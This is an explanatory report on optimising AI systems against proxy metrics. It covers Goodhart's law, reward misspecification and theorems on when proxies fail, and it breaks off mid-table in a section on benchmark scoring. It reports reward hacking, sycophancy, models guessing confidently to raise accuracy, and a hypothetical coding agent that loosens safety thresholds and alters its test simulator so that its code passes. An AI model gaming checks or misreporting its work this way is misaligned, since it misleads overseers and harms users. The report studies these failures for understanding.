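# Optimising AI systems against proxy metrics when the goal has no measurable definition

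## Turning a vague goal into a number

Optimising against a proxy metric means improving a number that stands in for something else. A video company wants satisfied viewers and counts the hours they watch. An AI laboratory wants helpful answers and trains its model to produce the kind that human raters preferred. Satisfaction and helpfulness cannot be measured directly, so people choose something related that they can count and set a machine to increase it. Ministries, schools and sales departments used proxies long before computers, but an AI system optimises them faster and tries far more alternatives than people could.

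A *goal* is what the people in charge want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *metric* is a rule that turns observations into a number, and it becomes a *proxy* when someone optimises it in place of a goal that it only partly tracks. Optimisation usually happens in a loop. A program proposes a change, an *evaluator* (another program, a model or a person) scores it, and the program keeps the change if the score went up. Examples include reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward, and a coding agent that rewrites a program overnight and keeps whichever version does best on a set of tests.

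Engineers mostly use proxies because they have no alternative. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system meant to serve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so the engineers use click-through rates or watch time instead.

### Two versions of a support assistant

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of metric matters. A company runs a chatbot that helps customers with their accounts, and it has two versions to choose between.

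| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per session | 10 | 4 |
| Users who return the next day | 40% | 30% |
| Problems solved | 50% | 60% |

A manager who asks the team to "improve engagement" gets version A, which is ahead on messages and return visits, while one who asks for solved problems gets version B. The team can't tell from these figures which manager is right. A customer may send ten messages because they are absorbed or because they have had to explain the fault four times, and may come back the next day out of loyalty or because they are still locked out. "Engagement" is also a loose name for how much people use or react to a product, so a team that measured it by customers' ratings might well have ended up with B.

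Combining the measures into one score doesn't avoid the choice between them. A plain average of the return rate and the solution rate gives both versions 45%. Slightly more weight on returns makes A win, and slightly more on solutions makes B win. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides what the goal is, possibly without noticing.

### From a word to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things that can't be measured directly, and some AI researchers now borrow their methods. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) uses a four-level scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The top level is the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word such as "helpful". The second is the systematised concept, which is an explicit definition. The third is the measurement instrument, such as a questionnaire,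 a set of instructions for raters or a test suite. The bottom level is the measurements themselves. An optimisation loop adds a further step, in which a program acts on the measurements.

Meaning can be lost at every step from the word to the number. In defining the word, the support team might take "helpful" to mean "solves the problem that the customer typed in", which leaves out the customer who asked the wrong question. *Position* (2025), a later version of the argument, separates conceptual debates, about whether a definition reflects the most important parts of the original idea, from operational debates, about whether the instrument fits the definition. The separation matters in practice because the two debates need different people, and improving the questionnaire won't settle a disagreement about what helpfulness is. According to the 2024 paper, if nobody has written the definition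 down, anyone who wants to dispute it has to infer it from the instrument, which is hard for people outside machine learning.

When teams turn a definition into a metric, they usually lose the parts that are hard to count. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks whether an evaluation covers everything it is supposed to measure or only an easily measurable subset. Many teams never reach that question because they skip the definition. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes evaluators who start from a nebulous idea, such as stereotyping, and go straight to asking crowdworkers whether an output is stereotyping. Each crowdworker then has to supply their own definition, and the published figure averages over all of them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that many AI benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack this sort of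 evidence. That seems too harsh, since a crude test can still catch a badly broken system, but it is a fair warning against reading much into small differences in score.

Applying the measure moves the number a little further from the goal. For example, two raters may mark the same answer differently, or a satisfaction survey may reach only the customers who stayed to the end of the chat.

The optimiser comes last and receives only the number. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the whole process as compression, in which a rich set of wishes about truth, tone and safety is reduced to one score, so quite different behaviours can score the same. For example, a flawed evaluator might give a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated one equal marks. This may do little harm when nobody is optimising for the score and most of the proofs people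 submit are honest attempts. But nothing steers a search for high scores towards the valid proof, and Wang and colleagues argue that the search will drift towards fabricated proofs because they are easier to produce. They offer this as a hypothesis to organise a large literature.

### Three mistakes that look alike

An optimised system can disappoint for three different reasons, and each needs a different fix, though people tend to call all of them "reward hacking".

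The request may have been *under-specified*, meaning that its wording fits several metrics, which can rank the same outcomes differently. If the request is "Improve the assistant", a team could raise any one of those metrics and claim success. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, examined failures on 33 tasks to identify which kinds of missing information had led to them. When the instructions didn't specify the output, agents produced work that was technically correct on some reading but fell short of what the user needed. When the instructions left out context, agents made systematically wrong assumptions. In these cases the agents had not cheated, but had filled in the missing information badly.

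*Misspecification* means that the chosen metric ranks some outcomes differently from the goal. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, *r\**(*x*, *y*) is the true worth of an output *y* in response to a prompt *x*, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) is the proxy. The proxy is misspecified whenever it doesn't rank the outputs in the same order as *r\**. If the company wants solved problems and the team scores messages per session, then *r\** ranks B above A but *r̃* reverses that order, so an optimiser that works perfectly will deliver A.

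The definition depends on how outputs are ranked. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high still shows which of two rooms is warmer, and a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount still shows which of two versions is better. Wang and colleagues also define a "proxy gap", the difference *r\** − *r̃*, but a large gap does harm only where it varies enough between outputs to reverse their ranking.

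*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, or that damage it. Suppose the support team drops message counts and scores the share of problems solved, counting a problem as solved if the customer does not write again within a day. This measure is sensible for an assistant that nobody has tuned against it. But an optimisation loop that runs on it for a month may settle on replies so discouraging that customers give up, or on a link to a form that leads nowhere. The score would then rise while fewer people got their accounts back.

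*AI Finds A Way* (2026) classes both wrong metrics and exploited ones as reward hacking. It distinguishes cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the reward is reasonable but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. Designers usually have to rewrite the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and environments specify a task jointly. Any proxy that an optimiser hacks was also misspecified all along, since it scored the dead-end form above an honest attempt at help. Knowing this is not much use to a designer, because some flaws are easier to foresee than others. Anyone could have seen before launch that counting messages rewards long-winded failure, but people are likely to notice the dead-end form only after a search has found it.

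Many writers use "specification gaming" as a synonym for reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training, and "deployment-time specification gaming" for exploiting flaws in a task once the model is in use. It counts sycophancy as a form of deployment-time specification gaming. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025.

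Pan and colleagues (2022) gave an early classification of misspecified rewards, using simulated traffic as an example. In *misweighting*, the proxy measures the right things but weights them wrongly. A traffic controller should keep both commuting times and hard acceleration down, for example, but the reward gives too little weight to acceleration. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a *scope* error, the proxy covers too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion into local streets.

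They then trained agents on nine such proxies in four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They found that five of the nine proxies led to a fall in the true reward. In the best-known case, an ontological one, the reward was average speed and a learned policy controlled a car waiting to join a highway. Small models merged, but larger models stopped the car on the ramp for good, because the many cars already on the highway then never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never reached its destination. These were small simulated systems, and nine proxies are too few to show which type of error is the most dangerous. The results do show that a flawed metric can be harmless, as four of these were.

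### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law, the general suspicion that measures become less reliable once they are used for control, is named after Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. In 1970 the Bank published work of his that found a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money in Britain, incomes and interest rates. If the relationship held, interest rates alone could keep the money supply steady, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, which ended in 1971. Goodhart (1997) writes in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. Broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for.

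Goodhart attributes much of it to the change of regime, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks that were now free to compete offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Such deposits increase the money supply without anyone buying or making anything. The narrower measure of money stayed predictable. Goodhart noticed that these relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the one that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

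Goodhart turned the observation into a joke for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds in the entry, though most retellings omit it, that the authorities who set a target also want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation of the figures that they see.

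The American psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached much the same conclusion about social programmes, and did so before Goodhart, according to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's remark. Nichols and Berliner apply the law to high-stakes testing in American schools. A school that drills its pupils for an exam gets a worse measure of their learning, and the pupils may also learn less.

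The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the spread of auditing in British universities, drew on an essay Keith Hoskin had published the year before. FORRT's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart's Law*, quotes her sentence: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is neater than Goodhart's original but omits his words "tend to". Taken literally, it is too strong, because a pupil can still learn something from an hour of exam practice. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say the trouble begins when people have optimised a metric so hard that more optimisation is useless or harmful. They also complain that one name covers several distinct mechanisms. Researchers who formalise the law try to identify where that point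 lies.

### The claim at issue

People complain that AI systems produce work that misses the point and sounds confident, which is a more specific problem than a measure becoming unreliable. The claim to be tested is that an undefined objective leads to confident but unhelpful behaviour. Here, "confident" may describe either the tone of the output or the report of an improvement.

This could happen in at least three ways. A loop will pick a winner whether or not its metric is related to the goal, so comparing message counts gives version A a clear win even if no one has established that longer chats are better. Evaluators may also reward answers for sounding certain. Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the traits that reliably won human approval in training and that optimisation then exploits. Finally, a summary score can hide total failure on one type of request. Version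 B's 60% might mean that it answered every billing question but helped none of the customers who were locked out.

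## What mathematical models show about optimising an imperfect measure

A score can keep rising long after the quality it is meant to measure has started to fall. Mathematical models identify conditions under which this must happen. The models leave out nearly everything about a real product, but the conditions are exact, so a team can compare them with its own case. Some models are about objectives that omit part of what people want, and others are about measures that cover the whole goal but contain errors.

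### Objectives that leave things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by *L* attributes, all of which matter to some person. The utility *U* of a state is how good it is for that person, and it increases whenever any attribute increases. Resources are limited, so a constraint rules out states in which every attribute is high. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives a machine a proxy that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the machine changes the world in small steps to increase the proxy. They assume almost nothing else about how the machine searches.

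Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If the optimiser stopped while one of these attributes was still above that value, it could lower the attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the optimiser can't have finished. The argument doesn't require a bug or ill will, only an optimiser that will take resources from anything unscored to raise the score.

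The paper acknowledges that having some attributes at their floors may not be disastrous. Theorem 2 gives two conditions for unlimited harm. The first is that the feasible states worth at least *u* form a compact set, for every level *u*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than *u*. The paper proves that this condition holds if, among other things, each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses. The second condition is that at least one unnamed attribute has a low enough floor. If both conditions hold, utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer chose. If compactness fails, a machine can maximise some proxy without this loss.

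The paper's example is a content recommender whose four attributes are advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers use A + B as their proxy.

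A simplified version can be worked by hand. It assumes that no attribute can fall below zero, that A equals B and that C equals D. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the paper's formulas.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to 5, utility rises with the proxy. By 7, the whole gain in utility is gone. Utility falls by almost two points as the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points. A team that tracked only A + B would see improvement throughout and no sign of the turn at 5, so it could confidently report success while its users lost out.

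In this version, utility stops falling at 14.14, which is worse than the starting point but not catastrophic. The floor of zero limits the loss, so the example illustrates Theorem 1 and not the unlimited loss of Theorem 2. The philosopher Sven Neth makes the same point in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two features, *x* and *y*, which can't fall below zero and must satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. True utility is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x* alone. Whether optimising the proxy does harm depends on how high utility was to begin with. A machine that starts with both features at 3 reduces utility from 6 to about 4.25, while one that starts with both at 2 raises it from 4 to the same 4.25.

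Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He suggests a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Theorem 1 then guarantees that optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. A research department that counts publications would meet the condition if no number of extra papers could make up for papers that had lost all significance. This seems to be the most usable result in the literature on omissions, because a team can discuss it without mathematics by asking, for each thing the metric leaves out, whether any score could compensate for losing it completely.

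### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change any attribute that the proxy doesn't include. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, because nothing else has changed. In the first row of the table, this remedy achieves nothing, because C and D already use up almost all the resources and A and B cannot both rise. If C and D had started at 5 instead of 7, A and B could have risen from 1 to 5, increasing utility from 12 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard in practice to stop a machine from changing a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

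The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The paper defines the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, relative to the resources this uses. In the first row, A and B are seven times as sensitive as C and D, so it makes sense to optimise A + B for the time being. At 5, all four are equally sensitive, and people should switch the machine off or give it something else to do. The paper proves that this procedure always increases utility if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine may waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

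Combining the remedies does better still. If the machine trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one while holding the rest fixed, and people keep updating the pair, the process converges on the best possible state. In the example, the machine would trade A against C until both reached 5, then do the same with B and D.

Neth replies that people can't find the most sensitive attributes without measuring all of them and true utility as well, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a weaker rule: stop when things seem to be getting worse, and try to build a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, but it requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Judging by the table, a short delay may do little harm. Stopping at 6 instead of 5 would lose about half a point of utility, though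 stopping at 7 would lose four points.

### Measures that contain errors

A metric can also cover the whole goal but measure it inaccurately. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write this as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* the goal and *ξ* the error. Optimising means keeping only the candidates with the highest *M*, but their *G* is what matters.

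Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as the selection becomes more and more severe.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | What happens to the measure |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Still tracks the goal among top scorers |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Gradually stops tracking the goal among top scorers |
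| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier defined the weak and strong forms by the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top scorers, which is near zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form. Some cases are therefore strong under the earlier definition but only weak under the later one.

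Errors that follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, are fairly harmless. Suppose that a team has 1,000 versions of a chatbot whose true quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each version's test score is its true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If the team could choose by true quality, it could expect to find a version with a quality of about 3.2. If it chooses by test score, it can expect a true quality of about 2.3. The chosen version's score will be about 4.6, so about half of the score is luck. Testing more versions still helps, since the top scorer out of a million would have a true quality of about 3.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that optimising the measure still improves true quality when the errors are correlated with the goal, as long as the two together follow a normal distribution and the goal varies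 more than the error.

Errors behave differently when their distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. For example, suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 versions whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. It scores 995 of them correctly, but a bug unrelated to quality adds bonuses to the other five, ranging from ten points to many thousands. The results with these invented figures are as follows.

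| Versions kept, by score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Top 500 | 0.75 |
| Top 100 | 0.93 |
| Top 10 | 0.75 |
| Top 1 | 0.50 |

Moderate selection works very well because the good versions it keeps far outnumber the five with faulty scores. Severe selection favours the versions whose scores the bug inflated. The top scorer is the one with the largest bonus, and on average it is no better than a version picked at random.

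El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the goal similarly rises and then falls when quality is spread evenly and errors follow a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. Along the way, the correlation between score and quality among top scorers turns negative. Under a power law, the larger the threshold an error exceeds, the more it tends to exceed it by. A poor version needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high score, so it tends to overshoot by more, and the worse versions end up with the higher scores. With exponential errors, whose tails are somewhat lighter, the goal levels off instead of falling.

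A high correlation is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds. When the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has an upper bound, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than roughly the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. When the goal also had a heavy tail, though a thinner one than the error, the harm in one of their examples began only when selection was as strict as about one candidate in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure gets better as selection becomes stricter, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an extremely good candidate than from a huge error.

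So far the errors have been independent of the goal, and at worst they could erase the gain. They can turn it into a loss if the largest errors occur on the worst candidates. Suppose an evaluator marks honest proofs consistently but occasionally gives a fabricated one an enormous score. Even if its average error were zero for both, a search for the highest score would still find fabrications. In Theorem 6, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same average and variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more frequent where the goal is lower. As selection tightens, the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi have a milder example in which the goal falls to its minimum of zero. It falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, so a team can't judge the danger from the tails without knowing how the errors relate to the goal.

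El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender. At each of 100 steps, the algorithm shows an item, the user says whether they wanted a higher or lower value, and the algorithm adjusts. The user's taste combines a fixed preference with the influence of the items they have already seen. The measure is the same as the goal except that it underestimates how strongly past items shape the user's taste. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, less than 2% of the best.

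They say the simulation shouldn't count as compelling evidence about real systems, and the details support their caution. In their formula, a perfect match between item and taste is worth about eleven times as much as a miss of one hundredth of a unit. With such a sharp peak, a small mistake about the user can easily ruin the result. A real recommender may have a much flatter peak. The simulation does show that a single wrong assumption about how users change can ruin the result without random noise.

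### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The models so far cover some of the mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish under Goodhart's law. Their *regressional* mechanism is the ordinary noise in the bell-curve example. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. They describe this as the easiest form to beat, since the team can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. But if every candidate's score is equally noisy, the discount doesn't change the ranking, so the team picks the same player, but with lower expectations. The discount can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. In the chatbot example, a score of 4 from the usual test implies a quality of 2, while a score of 3.5 from a test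 with half the spread of error implies 2.8.

In the *extremal* mechanism, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to extrapolating beyond one's data, and warn that the mechanism is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply. The recommender example fits this pattern because A + B is a good guide at 3 and a bad one at 7.

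The *causal* mechanism arises because two things can be correlated without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to favour length. Optimising against that reward model then makes answers longer without making them more informative. A team can test for this by intervening, for instance by padding some answers and checking whether they serve users any better. More data won't help if length and quality always occur together in it.

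Under the *adversarial* mechanism, somebody games the measure. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, summarise it as adversaries exploiting the chosen proxy, such as a seller who buys reviews. Gao and colleagues apply the term to a model that actively manipulates its own reward. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this and warned that the curves they measured might not hold for stronger ones. The theorems above don't model an opponent who studies the measure and adapts to it.

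In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues studied whether a proxy can be safe at all. They called a proxy *hackable* if the system could change its behaviour in a way that raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. They found that essentially every pair of reward functions has this problem, according to the summary in Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. The exceptions are trivial, such as a proxy that is the true reward on another scale.

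A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every behaviour correctly. Suppose a chatbot can evade a question, answer it briefly or answer it fully. The proxy gives these 0, 1 and 2 points, and their true values are 0, 1.5 and 2, in the same order. A chatbot that evades 45% of questions and answers the other 55% fully has an average proxy score of 1.1 and an average true value of 1.1. One that always answers briefly has a lower proxy score, 1, but a higher true value, 1.5. If a system can mix behaviours, its proxy therefore needs to get the relative gaps between them right as well as their order. This proxy would be safe if the chatbot had to choose one of the three behaviours and stick to it. Hackability means only that such a failure is possible. A designer would still not know how much harm it could do or whether training would ever lead to it.

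### Very capable optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents theorems about systems far more capable than the people who direct them. It studies objectives that are fixed in advance and score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. An untrained robot that behaves randomly falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to satisfy it, and hardly any such arrangement would suit people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two baselines.

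Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

*p* is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome. *D* is a statistical distance between the threshold and the random-objective baseline, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by *p* because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy needs a long list of acceptable fallbacks. The list gets longer as each outcome becomes less likely to be available. In the paper's example of a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

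The size of the bound depends heavily on both quantities. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and *p* at one in a billion, *D* is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a company could easily supply. The theorem gives only a minimum, so the true requirement could be far larger, but a tiny *p* alone doesn't show that it is "prohibitive".

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad gives no information about the others. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. If a group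 instead contained many outcomes that could be achievable independently of one another, the agent would be more likely to find one it could achieve, and the bound would shrink.

Their account of the danger is more convincing than the estimate of its size. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A random program could hardly do this, so they attribute the risk to competence. They also concede that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can usually change the objective once they see the problem. Their theorem covers only objectives that stay fixed, so it no longer applies after such a change.

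Another of their results, Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy at a limited strength does better than the untrained baseline, as long as that baseline includes some behaviours that are better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find the right strength.

Cross and colleagues look for the worst proxy that could pass a strict test of similarity to human values. Their simplest model has a finite number of possible states, each with a value from 0 to 1. If people consider no state perfect, a proxy that gets just one state's value wrong can be catastrophic, meaning that it leads to the worst state as optimisation becomes unlimited. They illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn.

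| Trains that turn | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both, and they crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three states out of four and still causes a crash. If people think some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of those and at least one more. For example, if 100 states out of 1,000 are perfect and people assign at least three different values overall, the proxy must be wrong about at least 101 states. If states vary continuously, no test of this sort is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. A proxy can match the true values except for a spike at the worst point that is too thin for the test to detect.

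A third theorem covers a case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left aside, in which the proxy includes every attribute but weights them wrongly. The optimiser then reaches a point where it can't raise one attribute without lowering another. People may value some of these points highly and others very little, and for each point there is a proxy that leads to it. In the recommender example, an objective that included all four attributes but gave revenue overwhelming weight would drive revenue (A) close to 10 and the others close to zero. True utility would be about 10, lower than the 14.14 reached when the objective left out two attributes. Adding the missing measures to a score therefore gives no protection unless someone has also thought about the weights.

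These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues admit that the spiked proxy is "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to agree well with human values. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy, which the model does not cover.

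They recommend systems that limit how hard they optimise, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This could help with the buggy evaluator, where a random choice from the top 100 versions has an average quality of 0.93, against 0.50 for the top scorer. But the advantage depends on the fraction chosen, and a quantiliser that drew from the top five would do no better than chance.

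### How much the proofs can settle

Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from this kind of mathematics in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for powerful general-purpose systems, because the gap between proxy and goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions under which optimisation improves the outcome. Since nobody can tell beforehand where further optimisation will start to do harm, they call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

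The models support the claim about the breaking point better than the claim about the default. In the recommender example, the proxy climbs smoothly past the best state, so its curve doesn't show where to stop. But bell-curve errors are not an unusual assumption, and a proxy becomes more reliable under optimisation pressure when the goal has heavier tails than the proxy's errors. Nobody has shown that these conditions are rare in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how often heavy tails occur in real applications.

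Such studies will be difficult. Measuring an error requires the true value as well as the score, and a team that relies on a proxy seldom knows the true value. Extreme errors are also rare by definition. If the team with the buggy evaluator checked a random 100 of its 1,000 versions by hand, it would miss all five faulty scores about 59% of the time and conclude that the evaluator was perfect. Checking the highest scorers would expose the bug immediately, but it would reveal little about good versions that the evaluator had scored too low.

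Missing attributes are even harder to find, because a team can't sample something it hasn't thought of. Even when a team knows that its proxy leaves something out, the theorems about omissions describe the eventual result of optimisation but not how soon it arrives. Neth notes that conclusions about the short run would require further assumptions about how the optimiser moves. A proxy that is certain to fail eventually might work well for a product's whole life, or it might do its harm by the end of the first night.

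## Why scoring rules teach models to guess with confidence

Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, is a proxy that rewards guessing, even though having an answer key makes it seem relatively safe. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under any such marking scheme, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

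People who rely on a model's answers usually prefer no answer to a wrong one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy scores a wrong answer and no answer the same, so it favours a model that guesses whenever it is in doubt. Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Guessing all 40 would raise its score by about 8 points on average, even though about 32 of the guesses would be wrong.

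| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points if each error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68% | −28 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

Penalising errors can make "I don't know" score better than a guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses *L* points and "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with a chance *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Kalai and colleagues set *L* at *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes answering worthwhile exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the test setter can choose how sure a model should be before it answers. The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5, 3 points for *t* = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0.75, three right answers offset one wrong one, so a model that is right three times out of four breaks even. Giving *t* points for "I don't know" and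 nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

Examiners have long known that scoring rules can encourage guessing. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT are among the tests that have used penalties for wrong answers or an equivalent, and candidates know the rule before they start.

### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, and they trace it to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a body of text. They prove that it will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination is avoidable, since a program could answer from a fixed database and refuse everything else. Later training could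 teach a model to answer "I don't know", and the argument about scoring is meant to explain why it has not solved the problem.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see what developers aim for. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade chat responses out of ten. Under its instructions, a fair response with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help solve the user's problem gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably get the lower mark, so WildBench may encourage bluffing too. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but Google and OpenAI were both publishing results on several of them.

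Two OpenAI models show how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues (2026) ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
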